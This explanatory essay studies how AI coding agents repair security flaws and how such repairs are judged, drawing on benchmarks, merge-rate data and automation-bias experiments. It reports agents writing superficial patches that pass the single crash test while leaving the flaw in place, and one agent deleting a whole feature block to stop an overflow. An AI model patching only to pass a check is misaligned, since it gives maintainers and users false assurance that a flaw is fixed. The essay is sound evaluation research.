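The defensive PHP fix at least makes the function safe, unlike an AI agent's patch described in *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). That patch was for CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language. When someone runs a Ruby program, a compiler translates it into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out.

The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments, the values a program gives to a function. For 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler puts each value in its own slot. For 15 or more, it packs them all into an array that takes a single slot.

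For one kind of assignment, the compiler applied this limit incorrectly. These assignments include two extra values, so 13 ordinary arguments make 15 values in total. The compiler should have started packing values into an array at 13 ordinary arguments, but it started at 14. With exactly 13, it left 15 separate values in their slots. The virtual machine handles a count of 15 as a packed array, so it used an ordinary value as the array's address and read memory it should not have touched.

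The crash report pointed to the virtual machine, where the bad read happened. The agent added a check there to confirm that the value was an array, which stopped the reported crash. The mruby developers corrected the limit in the compiler.

The agent's patch guarded only one of several routines in the virtual machine that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array, instead of part of a string, still caused the bad read. The patch also missed a less visible failure. If the first argument is an array, the new check succeeds, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as though it were the whole list of arguments. The program then continues with the wrong values, which a test that only looks for crashes cannot detect.

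### PatchBench

Shen and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in SEC-bench, an earlier collection of 300 repair tasks that judges each patch by one proof-of-concept input. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside those functions, but 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks still changed a function on the trace and passed.

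A crash trace only shows where the damage was detected, so an agent that starts there can pass the test before it has looked for the cause. A patch to code in the trace can still be right, because a program can sometimes stop bad data at more than one point.

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues released in September 2026, removes this shortcut. Its 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects, and in every task the right repair lies outside the functions on the crash trace. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code. They also wrote a reference fix for each task by hand and dropped tasks in which the developers' own fix had missed the cause.

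The researchers generated more inputs with two fuzzers, programs that automatically produce large numbers of altered inputs, and ran each for ten minutes. One started from the proof of concept and stayed close to its path through the code, while the other explored more widely. They then tried every input on both the original program and the version with the reference fix. Inputs that crashed only the original became extra attacks, and inputs that crashed neither became harmless test cases. The first fuzzer found a median of 33 extra attacks per flaw, compared with four for the second.

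A patch passes the full validation only if it stops every attack and causes no memory errors on the harmless inputs. The patched program must also give the same output on those inputs as the program with the reference fix, and pass the project's unit tests. The reference fix supplies the correct outputs, which automatically generated tests lacked in 2017.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents. These are the results for five of them:

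| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops all the attacks | Passes the full validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, from DARPA's AI competition | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

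On average, checking only the original crash made the agents look 1.83 times as successful as they were. It also ranked them in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth on the original crash but eighth on full validation, below the same agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

As the table shows, Codex's patches stopped the original crash but not all of the related attacks on about 15% of the tasks, so the flaw was still open. On another 22%, they stopped every attack but failed on harmless inputs or unit tests. The agents' patches rarely introduced new memory errors. They mostly went wrong by changing the program's output or breaking a unit test.

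Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the full validation. In 41 of them, it had added an incomplete check near the crash, as in mruby. For RDKit, a chemistry program, it enlarged one list just before the program wrote past the list's end, but the same bad values could still reach other lists. Some agents removed too much code. Buttercup, another system from DARPA's competition, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections. Checks so broad that they rejected valid input were less common than checks that were too narrow.

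When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

PatchBench selects flaws whose crash trace is misleading, so an agent's score on it probably understates how often the agent's fixes for ordinary flaws are right. PatchBench's validation also misses some bad patches. The researchers reviewed patches that had passed and found that 7.1% of those from Codex left part of the cause in place. A careful expert can usually spot such a patch by working out the cause independently, but *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that this takes too much labour for the number of flaws now waiting.

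### Memorised fixes

Models can also score well on old flaws by reproducing memorised fixes, which is why 1Password tested them only on recent ones. Shen and colleagues measured how closely the agents' patches on SEC-bench resembled the developers' fixes, using a score that compares the changed lines and the code around them. They treated any patch that scored above 0.75 out of 1 as probably memorised. On average, 25% of the patches from three agents scored above that level, compared with 11% when the same three models worked without an agent on an extract of the code.

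Memorised fixes are often correct, so memorisation does not explain why wrong fixes pass tests. But because of memorisation, a model's score on old flaws may not reliably predict how well it will handle new ones.

A patch's close resemblance to the reference fix is only weak evidence of memorisation. Some flaws have one natural repair, such as a length check on a particular line, and two programmers working independently might write almost the same patch. An agent that can test its work should arrive at that repair more often than a model with a single try. On PatchBench, where the researchers had altered the code, the share of apparently memorised patches fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents they checked. This fits the memorisation explanation, but the agents also often failed to find the right place to repair. About 40% of their patches changed a completely different part of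 the code from the reference fix.

Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, give some indirect support. They found that 14 older models had more success repairing 15 published Java flaws than 41 artificial variants of them. However, 28 of the variants came from just four of the flaws. If those four were unusually hard, they would lower the variants' score much more than the originals'.

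### The Northwestern study

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University compared an agent's success at stopping a crash with its success on the tests that developers later wrote. Their October 2026 study covers 112 security-related bugs in 84 open-source projects. Of the bugs, 62 are in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++.

To check each patch, they built the program, ran the proof of concept ten times, ran the project's existing tests, and finally ran the developer's test from the official fix. They repeated the proof of concept because some crashes happen only occasionally.

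| Claude model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The existing tests barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Sonnet 4.0's patches passed them more often than Opus 4.7's, although Sonnet 4.0 repaired far fewer bugs.

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 bugs but failed the developer's test on 33 (about a third) of them. Sonnet 4.0 failed on 44% of the bugs whose crash it had stopped, so the newer model did better on this measure too. If a benchmark counted only crashes, there would seem to be little room for improvement.

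The researchers also tried different instructions, this time with Sonnet 4.0. When they added instructions for building and testing the program, the agent stopped the crash for 92% of C and C++ bugs, up from 72%. Projects in these languages use many different build systems, and an agent has to build the program before it can test its patch. The 20-point rise is only five bugs, from a single run. Across all three languages, the share of crashes stopped rose by 3.6 points and the score on developers' tests rose by 2.7.

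The effect of showing the agent the proof of concept is better evidence of overfitting. In Go, the proof of concept was a short, readable program. When the agent could see it, the share of bugs whose crash it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, a gain of 16 bugs. The share whose fixes passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%, a gain of four. Showing the agent the C and C++ proofs of concept, which were mostly unreadable data files or plain text inputs, made no difference to either score.

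Published success rates are therefore hard to compare unless researchers explain what each agent could see and how they judged its patches. Definitions of "success" also vary. *ExploreRepair* (2026) counts a patch as successful if it stops the exploit and passes the project's unit tests. Patches that stop the exploit but fail those tests count towards an "overfitting rate". This method would catch the defensive PHP fix only if the unit tests included the test that the maintainers added.

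### Is a superficial fix worse than none?

Le and colleagues argue that a fix which stops the proof of concept from working but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance by hiding a flaw that is still there. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report on the study, applies the phrase to any patch that blocks the path to the crash but leaves the flaw in place.

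When a fix stops the proof of concept but leaves the flaw in place, the flaw can stay open for a long time because the team closes the alert and moves on. The team may also add the proof of concept to the project's tests, where it will pass every time and seem to confirm that the flaw is gone. Users who had switched off the vulnerable feature may switch it back on.

But a superficial fix can also stop real attacks. A case that Iranmanesh and colleagues describe shows both effects. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and an attacker could name a file in an archive so that it landed outside the intended folder. In 2016 the project's developers added a check that the file's full path began with the path of the folder. The check worked on the reported attack, but it compared characters instead of folder names:

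```
/tmp/x/target           the intended folder
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f    outside it, but starts with the same characters
```

An attacker could still write to any neighbouring folder whose name began with the same letters. The developers closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a folder separator after the name. For more than nine years before that, the project had an incomplete fix that blocked the most obvious attacks. The library's users were surely safer with it than with no check.

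The real comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that attacks arrive at a steady rate and that a superficial fix blocks a share *b* of them. If the fix delays a complete repair until month *n*, and the team would otherwise have made that repair in month *m*, then the superficial fix lets through more attacks when

(1 − *b*) × *n* > *m*

Suppose, for illustration, that the 2016 check blocked 90% of attacks. Over nine years, it would have let through about as many as 11 months with no check. Leaving the flaw open would have been better only if somebody had produced a complete repair within those 11 months. This calculation assumes the check blocked the same share of attacks throughout, which favors the fix because attackers look for ways around a patch once they can read it. It also ignores any damage from features that the fix breaks.

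It is often easy to find a way around a patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent repair 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs while another attacked the results. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack. The attacking agent's search was limited, so the true share may be higher.

Fixes written by people also create false assurance. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 7% of security patches do not fully fix their flaw and another 5% introduce a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 gaps in official fixes that the projects later closed, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix.

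"Strictly worse" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is closest to the truth when a fix blocks little beyond the exact proof of concept, or when a complete repair would otherwise have come soon. It may also hold when a fix turns a visible crash into a silent error, because people can at least notice a crash. But if nobody would act on a warning for years, even a partial fix could prevent a good deal of harm.

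### When strict tests reject valid fixes

A correct patch can fail a strict test. In one case that Le and colleagues describe, an agent correctly repaired a flaw in Fiber, a web framework for Go, and updated an existing test to cover the repair, as a careful programmer would. The maintainers had changed the same test in their official fix. When the evaluation software tried to insert the maintainers' version, the two sets of edits conflicted, and the software recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test.

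Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developer's tests. A benchmark without this step would penalise agents for writing their own tests.

Developers' tests can also be too narrow. A test might require the exact wording of an error message, for example, which a valid fix has no reason to match. Other tests check for behavior that the maintainers could reasonably have chosen differently. PHP's maintainers wanted `range(9.9, '0')` to return a list, but another language's designers might prefer an error. A third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches failed the developer's test, but some of these may have removed the flaw completely, so that figure is not necessarily the share that left users exposed.

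Comparing a program's output with that of a reference fix carries a similar risk, though PatchBench seems to have handled it well. Shen and colleagues compared only the final output, because two correct programs can reach the same answer by different steps. They also discarded inputs whose output varied from run to run. They examined 18 Codex patches that had failed only this comparison and judged all of them wrong.

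Developers write a test and a reference fix as part of repairing a flaw, so neither normally exists when a tool proposes the first repair for a new one. The reviewer usually sees only that the crash has stopped and the existing tests pass. Opus 4.7 met each of those conditions on at least 90% of the bugs in the Northwestern study, but passed the developer's test on only 61%.

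## Do developers adopt proposed fixes, and what does adoption show?

Developers leave most static-analysis warnings unresolved when they would have to write the fix themselves. When a tool proposes the fix, they commonly accept it 50% to 90% of the time. A merge shows only that someone agreed to the change, and they may not have checked it. Researchers and tool makers still tend to treat a high acceptance rate as a sign that the fixes are good.

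### Warnings with and without a fix

Developers fix fewer than 10% of static-analysis warnings, according to a widely repeated claim. *SpongeBugs* (Marcilio, Furia and colleagues, 2020) traces the claim to an earlier study, also led by Marcilio, in which developers of 246 Java projects that used SonarQube had fixed about 9% of the reported issues.

Some warnings are false alarms and many concern style, so the other 91% were not all neglected flaws. Marcilio and colleagues cite a study of 730 Java projects, which concluded that developers ignored most FindBugs warnings because they didn't consider them severe enough to fix.

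SpongeBugs is a rule-based tool that proposes fixes for 11 kinds of warning. For example, Java programmers sometimes write `new String("text")`, which makes a needless copy, and the tool replaces it with `"text"`. Researchers sent 946 of its fixes to 12 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 825 (87%), nearly all without changes.

The fix rates of 9% without an attached fix and 87% with one describe different warnings, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of attaching a fix. The researchers started with the rules whose warnings developers already fixed most often, then kept those that a small, local change could satisfy. For instance, they dropped a rule against writing file locations directly into the code because the right repair depends on the project. Most of the 11 remaining rules concern untidy code rather than bugs.

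Researchers submitted the fixes as pull requests, which probably also helped adoption, because maintainers are expected to answer a pull request but can easily ignore a warning in a long report. The 946 fixes came in only 38 pull requests, about 25 in each, so maintainers made far fewer than 946 separate decisions. Two of the projects were SonarQube and SpotBugs, whose maintainers write such rules and presumably care about them more than most developers do.

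Another tool of that period, Phoenix, learned its templates from repairs programmers had made in 517 projects. Developers accepted 19 pull requests containing its fixes, but its creators had chosen by hand which fixes to submit. A fair test of the benefit would show similar developers the same warnings but give proposed fixes to only half of the developers.

### Dependabot's security updates

GitHub's bot Dependabot has been proposing security fixes on a large scale since 2019. Most programs use libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. When GitHub's database lists a vulnerability in a library, Dependabot opens a pull request that moves the project to the lowest version without the flaw. The library's developers have already written the fix, so the main risk is that the new version breaks something in the project.

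In *Securing Dependencies*, which extends a 2023 study, Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues followed 4,195 of these updates in 978 active JavaScript projects for a year. Developers merged 57% of them, half of those within a day and three-quarters within eleven days.

An unmerged update did not necessarily leave the project exposed. The researchers also traced the 4,978 vulnerabilities behind the updates:

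| What happened to the vulnerability | Share of 4,978 |
|---|---|
| Developers merged Dependabot's fix | 53.5% |
| Developers repaired it by hand | 30.3% |
| Nobody repaired it during the study | 16.3% |

Developers manually repaired about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities for which they had not used Dependabot's fix. Half of these manual repairs took at least six weeks. In 220 of the manual repairs, the developer chose exactly the version that Dependabot had suggested, even though a newer one was available. These cases count as failures in the merge rate, but the suggestion may well have guided the repair.

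Other projects merge Dependabot's pull requests somewhat more often, though still less often than those by people. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that maintainers of Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis, merged 68.6% of Dependabot's pull requests and 88.7% of those by people. In nf-core, a collection of scientific data pipelines, *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) found rates of 72.1% and 96.9%. Both studies count all of the bot's updates, including those unrelated to security.

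Pull requests also miss many repairs. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, examined 1,677 cases in which a Java project had moved to a repaired version of a library. In 41.7% of them, they found no linked pull request or issue. They then compared how long the projects had taken after the library's developers released the repair:

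| Use of Dependabot at the time | Cases | Median delay | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

With version updates, the bot proposes every new release of a library, whether or not it fixes a vulnerability. These updates are faster partly because the bot opens a pull request as soon as the release appears, while a security update must wait until somebody publishes the vulnerability. In the most common cases, developers opened or received a pull request two to three months after publication and then merged it within a week.

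Hasan and colleagues also read a sample of 171 pull requests and issues, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Projects took a median of 9 days to adopt changes opened by bots and 89 days to adopt those opened by developers. Many projects apparently fixed a vulnerability during routine maintenance, not in response to a warning. A ready-made change seems to have helped even when nobody mentioned the vulnerability.

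These delays don't show how much Dependabot itself speeds up repairs, because a team that sets up version updates probably looks after its libraries better anyway. The study also covers only cases where the project eventually updated and the researchers could trace the update. These are under 4% of the 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable library.

### GitHub's figures for Copilot Autofix

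The best-known figure for Copilot Autofix is that developers repair vulnerabilities three times faster with it. GitHub based this on customer data from the tool's public beta, between May and July 2024. Developers who used a suggested fix committed it after a median of 28 minutes, while those who resolved alerts by hand took 1.5 hours. For SQL injection, the times were 18 minutes and 3.7 hours.

Developers decided which alerts went into which group. If a suggestion was obviously right, they could accept it quickly, and the alert counted towards Autofix. If it was wrong, they had to write their own fix, and the alert presumably counted as manual, including the time spent on the bad suggestion. The Autofix group was therefore faster partly because its alerts were easier to fix.

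GitHub has since reported that Autofix fixed more than 460,000 alerts in 2025, in an average of 0.66 hours compared with 1.29 hours without it. That is about twice as fast, rather than the three times reported earlier, but the earlier figure compared medians, which are not directly comparable with averages. A sample dashboard in GitHub's *Mean time to remediate metric for CodeQL pull request alerts* (2025) shows a much smaller gap, 15.6 hours against 17.4, but the image only illustrates a new feature.

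Even the number of fixed alerts depends on how GitHub counts them. GitHub's *More accurate Copilot Autofix usage metrics on security overview* (2025) announced in December that customers' past totals would change because the company was recalculating them. None of these announcements gives the number of suggestions that developers saw, so the share they accepted can't be calculated from them.

The agent that GitHub introduced in 2026 may have a higher acceptance rate even if its fixes are no better. GitHub replaced a free button for generating fixes with one that uses paid credits. Teams will probably spend credits on alerts they already intend to fix, and so merge a larger share of the fixes they generate.

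### Pull requests from AI agents

Much of the research on AI agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, mostly in the first three quarters of 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these results describe an early generation.

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 1,293 security-related pull requests in the dataset, of which 1,130 had been merged or closed. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those 1,130, but only 53.9% of the ones meant to fix a vulnerability. They merged 79.2% of 634 security-related pull requests that people had submitted to some of the same projects.

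Maintainers also merged agents' security changes less often than agents' other changes. Siddiq and colleagues attribute this partly to closer scrutiny, but in their data the length of the change's description seems to matter more. When the description had at most 69 words, maintainers merged about 86% of agents' security changes and 84% of their other changes. Three-quarters of the security changes had longer descriptions, and maintainers merged 53.4% of these, compared with 60.2% of other changes with longer descriptions. The researchers did not account for description length when comparing agents with people.

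Merge rates differed widely between agents. Maintainers merged 86.6% of security changes by OpenAI's Codex and 49.6% of those by GitHub's Copilot. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found a similar gap for bug fixes in general, with 81.6% for Codex and 42.4% for Copilot.

Codex's security changes were open for a median of about four minutes. Their descriptions had a median of 42 words, compared with 336 for Copilot's, so the changes may have been simpler and quicker to review. But the short time could also mean that people merged them without reading them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make programs faster, found that when the person operating an agent merges its work, they usually do so within minutes and without leaving a review.

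Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite an estimate that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that when agents' pull requests did receive a review, other AI agents were the only reviewers in 57.6% of cases. The figure for people's pull requests was almost as high, at 52.9%, so light human review is not confined to agents' work. Records can also miss human review, because a maintainer can read a change carefully without leaving a comment.

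Reviewers may not care much how well an AI agent explains its fix. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) studied 675 security-related pull requests and found that the quality of the agent's commit message (a short description of the change) had little effect on acceptance. Some of these pull requests introduced new weaknesses, including injection flaws.

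### The first week of Patch the Planet

Trail of Bits and OpenAI began Patch the Planet, an open-source repair programme, in June 2026. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI promises that security engineers will review the findings before maintainers receive a selection of them.

On 22 June, Trail of Bits (2026) published a list of the first week's 64 pull requests. Maintainers had merged 37, and the other 27 were still open. Maintainers wrote at least nine of the merged changes themselves in response to reports from Trail of Bits. Excluding those nine, maintainers had merged 28 of 55, or about half.

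That is a quick response from busy volunteers, but not a success rate for security patches. The list has headings only for merged and open pull requests, so it would not include a refusal like the one by freenginx's maintainers. Some merged changes added features or automated checks instead of repairing a flaw, and Trail of Bits suggests these were arguably its best contributions.

The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, merged eight of their own fixes within hours of receiving private reports. The maintainers of the Go programming language asked for reports without patches, and all 18 Go reports on the list were still open. The flaws may have differed in urgency, but a report without a patch can evidently work very well when maintainers have the time and knowledge to act on it.

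### Why developers refuse fixes

Developers rarely explain a refusal. Mohayeji and colleagues found 213 cases in which they gave a reason for rejecting a Dependabot update, ignoring it or making the repair themselves:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| How the project is run, such as managing its code on another site | 68 |
| Compatibility, usually because the update would break something | 59 |
| How the project uses the library, if it uses it at all | 39 |
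| Limits of the bot, such as proposing a change to the wrong branch | 22 |
| Dissatisfaction with the bot | 20 |
| Other | 5 |

Only the compatibility cases are mainly about whether the change would work. The largest group provides almost no evidence about the fixes, since 50 of its 68 cases came from projects whose GitHub page was just a copy of code they managed elsewhere. In 11 cases, developers who were tired of the bot deleted the files that list their exact library versions, so that the alerts would stop. Those projects became harder to check, and any vulnerable libraries remained in them.

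Rejections of AI agents' pull requests are similarly hard to interpret. A maintainer may close a good fix because someone else has already solved the problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual review of 717 pull requests, concludes that an agent can't be judged by outcomes alone.

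### What a merge rate can show

A merge rate depends on both the fixes and the reviewers. Suppose that a share *q* of the proposed fixes is correct, and that reviewers merge a share *a* of the correct ones and a share *w* of the wrong ones. Then

merge rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

Two teams could receive the same fixes, 60% of them correct. If one team checks every fix and merges only the correct ones, while the other merges an arbitrary 60% without reading any, both have a merge rate of 60%. But the first team has merged no wrong fixes, while about 40% of the second team's merged fixes are wrong.

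Some projects seem to decide by habit instead of judging each fix. Among JavaScript projects that received five to ten Dependabot updates, at least a quarter merged none and at least a quarter merged all of them. The average merge rate was 54% with or without automated tests. But developers dealt with critical vulnerabilities sooner than minor ones, so they weren't ignoring the content of the alerts.

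Trust in the author also affects adoption. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared changes to the files that configure servers and cloud services. Within the same project, and allowing for the size of the change, maintainers merged agents' changes less often than people's. The merge rate was 4 percentage points lower when nobody had disclosed that an agent wrote the change, and 10 points lower when somebody had. The raw merge rates were 87.4% for undisclosed agents, 76.3% for disclosed agents and 78.9% for people. Undisclosed agents had the highest raw rate because they mostly worked in projects that merge nearly everything.

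How often developers later revert a change (undo it completely) or somebody has to repair it is more informative. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one within 30 days. A simple search for fixes to the same files suggested that 22.9% of agents' merged changes needed repair, but the researchers confirmed only 4.5% after checking each match. In projects where both agents and people had contributed, the odds that a change needed a confirmed repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people.

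Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts, also using AIDev. Reverts and repairs rank the agents differently:

| Author of the change | Security changes merged (Siddiq and colleagues) | Changes later reverted (Kraishan) | Merged changes with a confirmed repair (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
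| People | 79.2% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex's work looks better than people's when measured by reverts but worse when measured by later repairs. The studies selected different pull requests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Developers can also either revert a bad change or repair it, so a project where they usually repair will have few reverts and many repairs. Both measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, as is usually the case when a security fix fails quietly.

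Mohayeji and colleagues found that developers had not reverted any merged Dependabot updates, and took this as a sign that the updates fitted smoothly into the projects. But 133 of the merged updates, around one in eighteen, left a vulnerable version of the library in place. A bug made Dependabot correct only one of several entries in a file that records library versions. The programs kept working, so developers had no reason to undo the updates.

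Checking again for the original problem would have caught these cases. When the researchers reproduced the bug, GitHub's security alert stayed open after the merge. Repeating the check works well for library versions, which a tool can look up. It is less reliable for incomplete repairs like the one in plexus-utils, which may go unnoticed until somebody finds another vulnerability in the same code.

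To tell whether a low merge rate reflects bad fixes or neglect, researchers need to check whether developers repaired the flaw some other way, as Mohayeji and colleagues did for Dependabot. For Copilot Autofix, GitHub should be able to see how many suggestions it offered, how many developers committed, and how often the same alert came back. If GitHub published all three numbers, readers could judge the tool far better than they can from a total of 460,000 fixed alerts.

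## Do people check less when they are given a recommendation and not only a warning?

Merging a fix shows that someone accepted it, but not how carefully they read it. Researchers can measure checking more directly by planting errors in an automated aid's advice and counting how many people follow the wrong advice. In studies of pilots, doctors and students in simulated control rooms, people often did. Most direct comparisons found that recommending an action misled people more than describing the problem did. But one careful experiment found no difference, and plain warnings can also mislead people badly.

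Automation bias, or relying on an aid instead of checking for oneself, causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it, like a programmer who skips a file because the scanner found nothing there. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice, like the programmer who merges the line that deletes OR from the online shop's query.

A tool that only flags problems can cause both errors, since a programmer may respond to a false alarm by changing code that was fine. A tool that also proposes fixes can mislead people in another way, because it may correctly identify a problem but suggest the wrong fix.

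### The four stages of automation

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over from a person into four stages. The table applies them to a hospital and to a security tool:

| Stage | In a hospital | In a security tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Picking out a patient's abnormal readings | Reading the code and tracing data through it |
| Analysing it | Combining the readings into a diagnosis | Reporting an injection flaw on a particular line |
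| Choosing an action | Recommending a treatment | Proposing a patch |
| Carrying it out | Giving the drug through an automatic pump | Merging the patch without approval |

A machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. For example, when choosing an action, it might list several options, recommend one, or act unless somebody objects. It can also diagnose a problem automatically but leave the treatment entirely to a doctor.

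A warning is part of the analysis stage, and a proposed fix is part of the stage of choosing an action. The two can be hard to separate because some warnings have an obvious remedy. For example, an alert that a drug is dangerous for a patient more or less amounts to a recommendation not to prescribe it.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) used an early version of the stages but did not argue for stopping at warnings. It recommended extensive automation for gathering and presenting information, as well as aids to help controllers decide how to keep aircraft apart.

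### Direct comparisons

*Status or recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) reported an early comparison using a simulated air-defence task, in which people had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. The aid gave them its identification of the aircraft, a recommended action, or both. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered more among people who received recommendations than among those who received only the identification.

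Sarter and Schroeder ran a similar test with pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Either can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall require nearly opposite responses, so mistaking one for the other is dangerous. The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that also recommended what to do. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches to landing.

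Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots without an aid, and the drop was larger with the command display. Pilots followed bad advice even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The groups of nine were too small to estimate the size of the difference among pilots in general, but its direction matches the air-defence result.

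Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found the same pattern in 2007 when they used simulated military command decisions to compare an aid that only supplied information with three that gave increasing help with the decision. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that wrong advice in that study reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best decision.

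In these experiments, people given a recommendation received more advice than people given a status display, which could explain part of the difference. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, avoided this problem by changing only the wording. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

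Some participants received advice from a language model. It appeared either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The researchers had trained one version of the model to favour calling the police when the man was African-American or Muslim. The table shows how much the model's advice changed the odds that a participant called the police:

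| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Others | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean the advice had no influence. With a ratio of 2.82, a clinician who would otherwise have called the police in a quarter of cases would do so in almost half. Recommendations from the biased model also made participants significantly more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, a bias that participants without advice did not show. Flags from the same model had no such effect.

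This is good evidence that wording matters, but flags were safer partly because people paid less attention to them. The non-experts' response to flags was too weak to distinguish from no response, even when the model was unbiased. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags, but less than to its recommendations. When people pay less attention to flags, they also benefit less from the correct ones. Developers similarly leave most bare warnings unresolved.

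The experiment also leaves out the effort that a proposed fix can save. Participants could choose the police or medical help with equal ease, but a programmer who rejects a patch usually has to write another, and so has an extra reason to accept it. Perhaps because of results like these, some researchers now question whether tools should be designed to give recommendations. *Beyond Recommendations* (Feger, Dullenkopf and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI support for pilots, cites research that treats recommendations as a core cause of inappropriate reliance.

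### Evidence against a sharp boundary

Manzey and colleagues expected more automation to produce more commission errors, but they did not find this. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm signaled a fault, the student had to identify it and order the right repair. One group had only the alarm. The other three groups also had an aid, which gave the first a diagnosis, the second a diagnosis with recommended actions, and the third a diagnosis and a plan that the aid would carry out once the student agreed.

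The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then got one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

| Help with the fault | Students misled by the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair | 5 of 14 |

In the group given only an alarm, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The specific diagnosis seems to have caused the errors, and adding recommended actions made no clear difference. Most static analysis findings include a diagnosis, so a software tool that only flags problems may already introduce much of the bias.

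With 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The error was also always in the diagnosis, so everyone with an aid had something wrong to follow. The experiment therefore didn't test cases where a tool finds a real flaw but proposes a bad patch, as happened often in 1Password's FLAWED study. In those cases, a plain warning would have contained no error.

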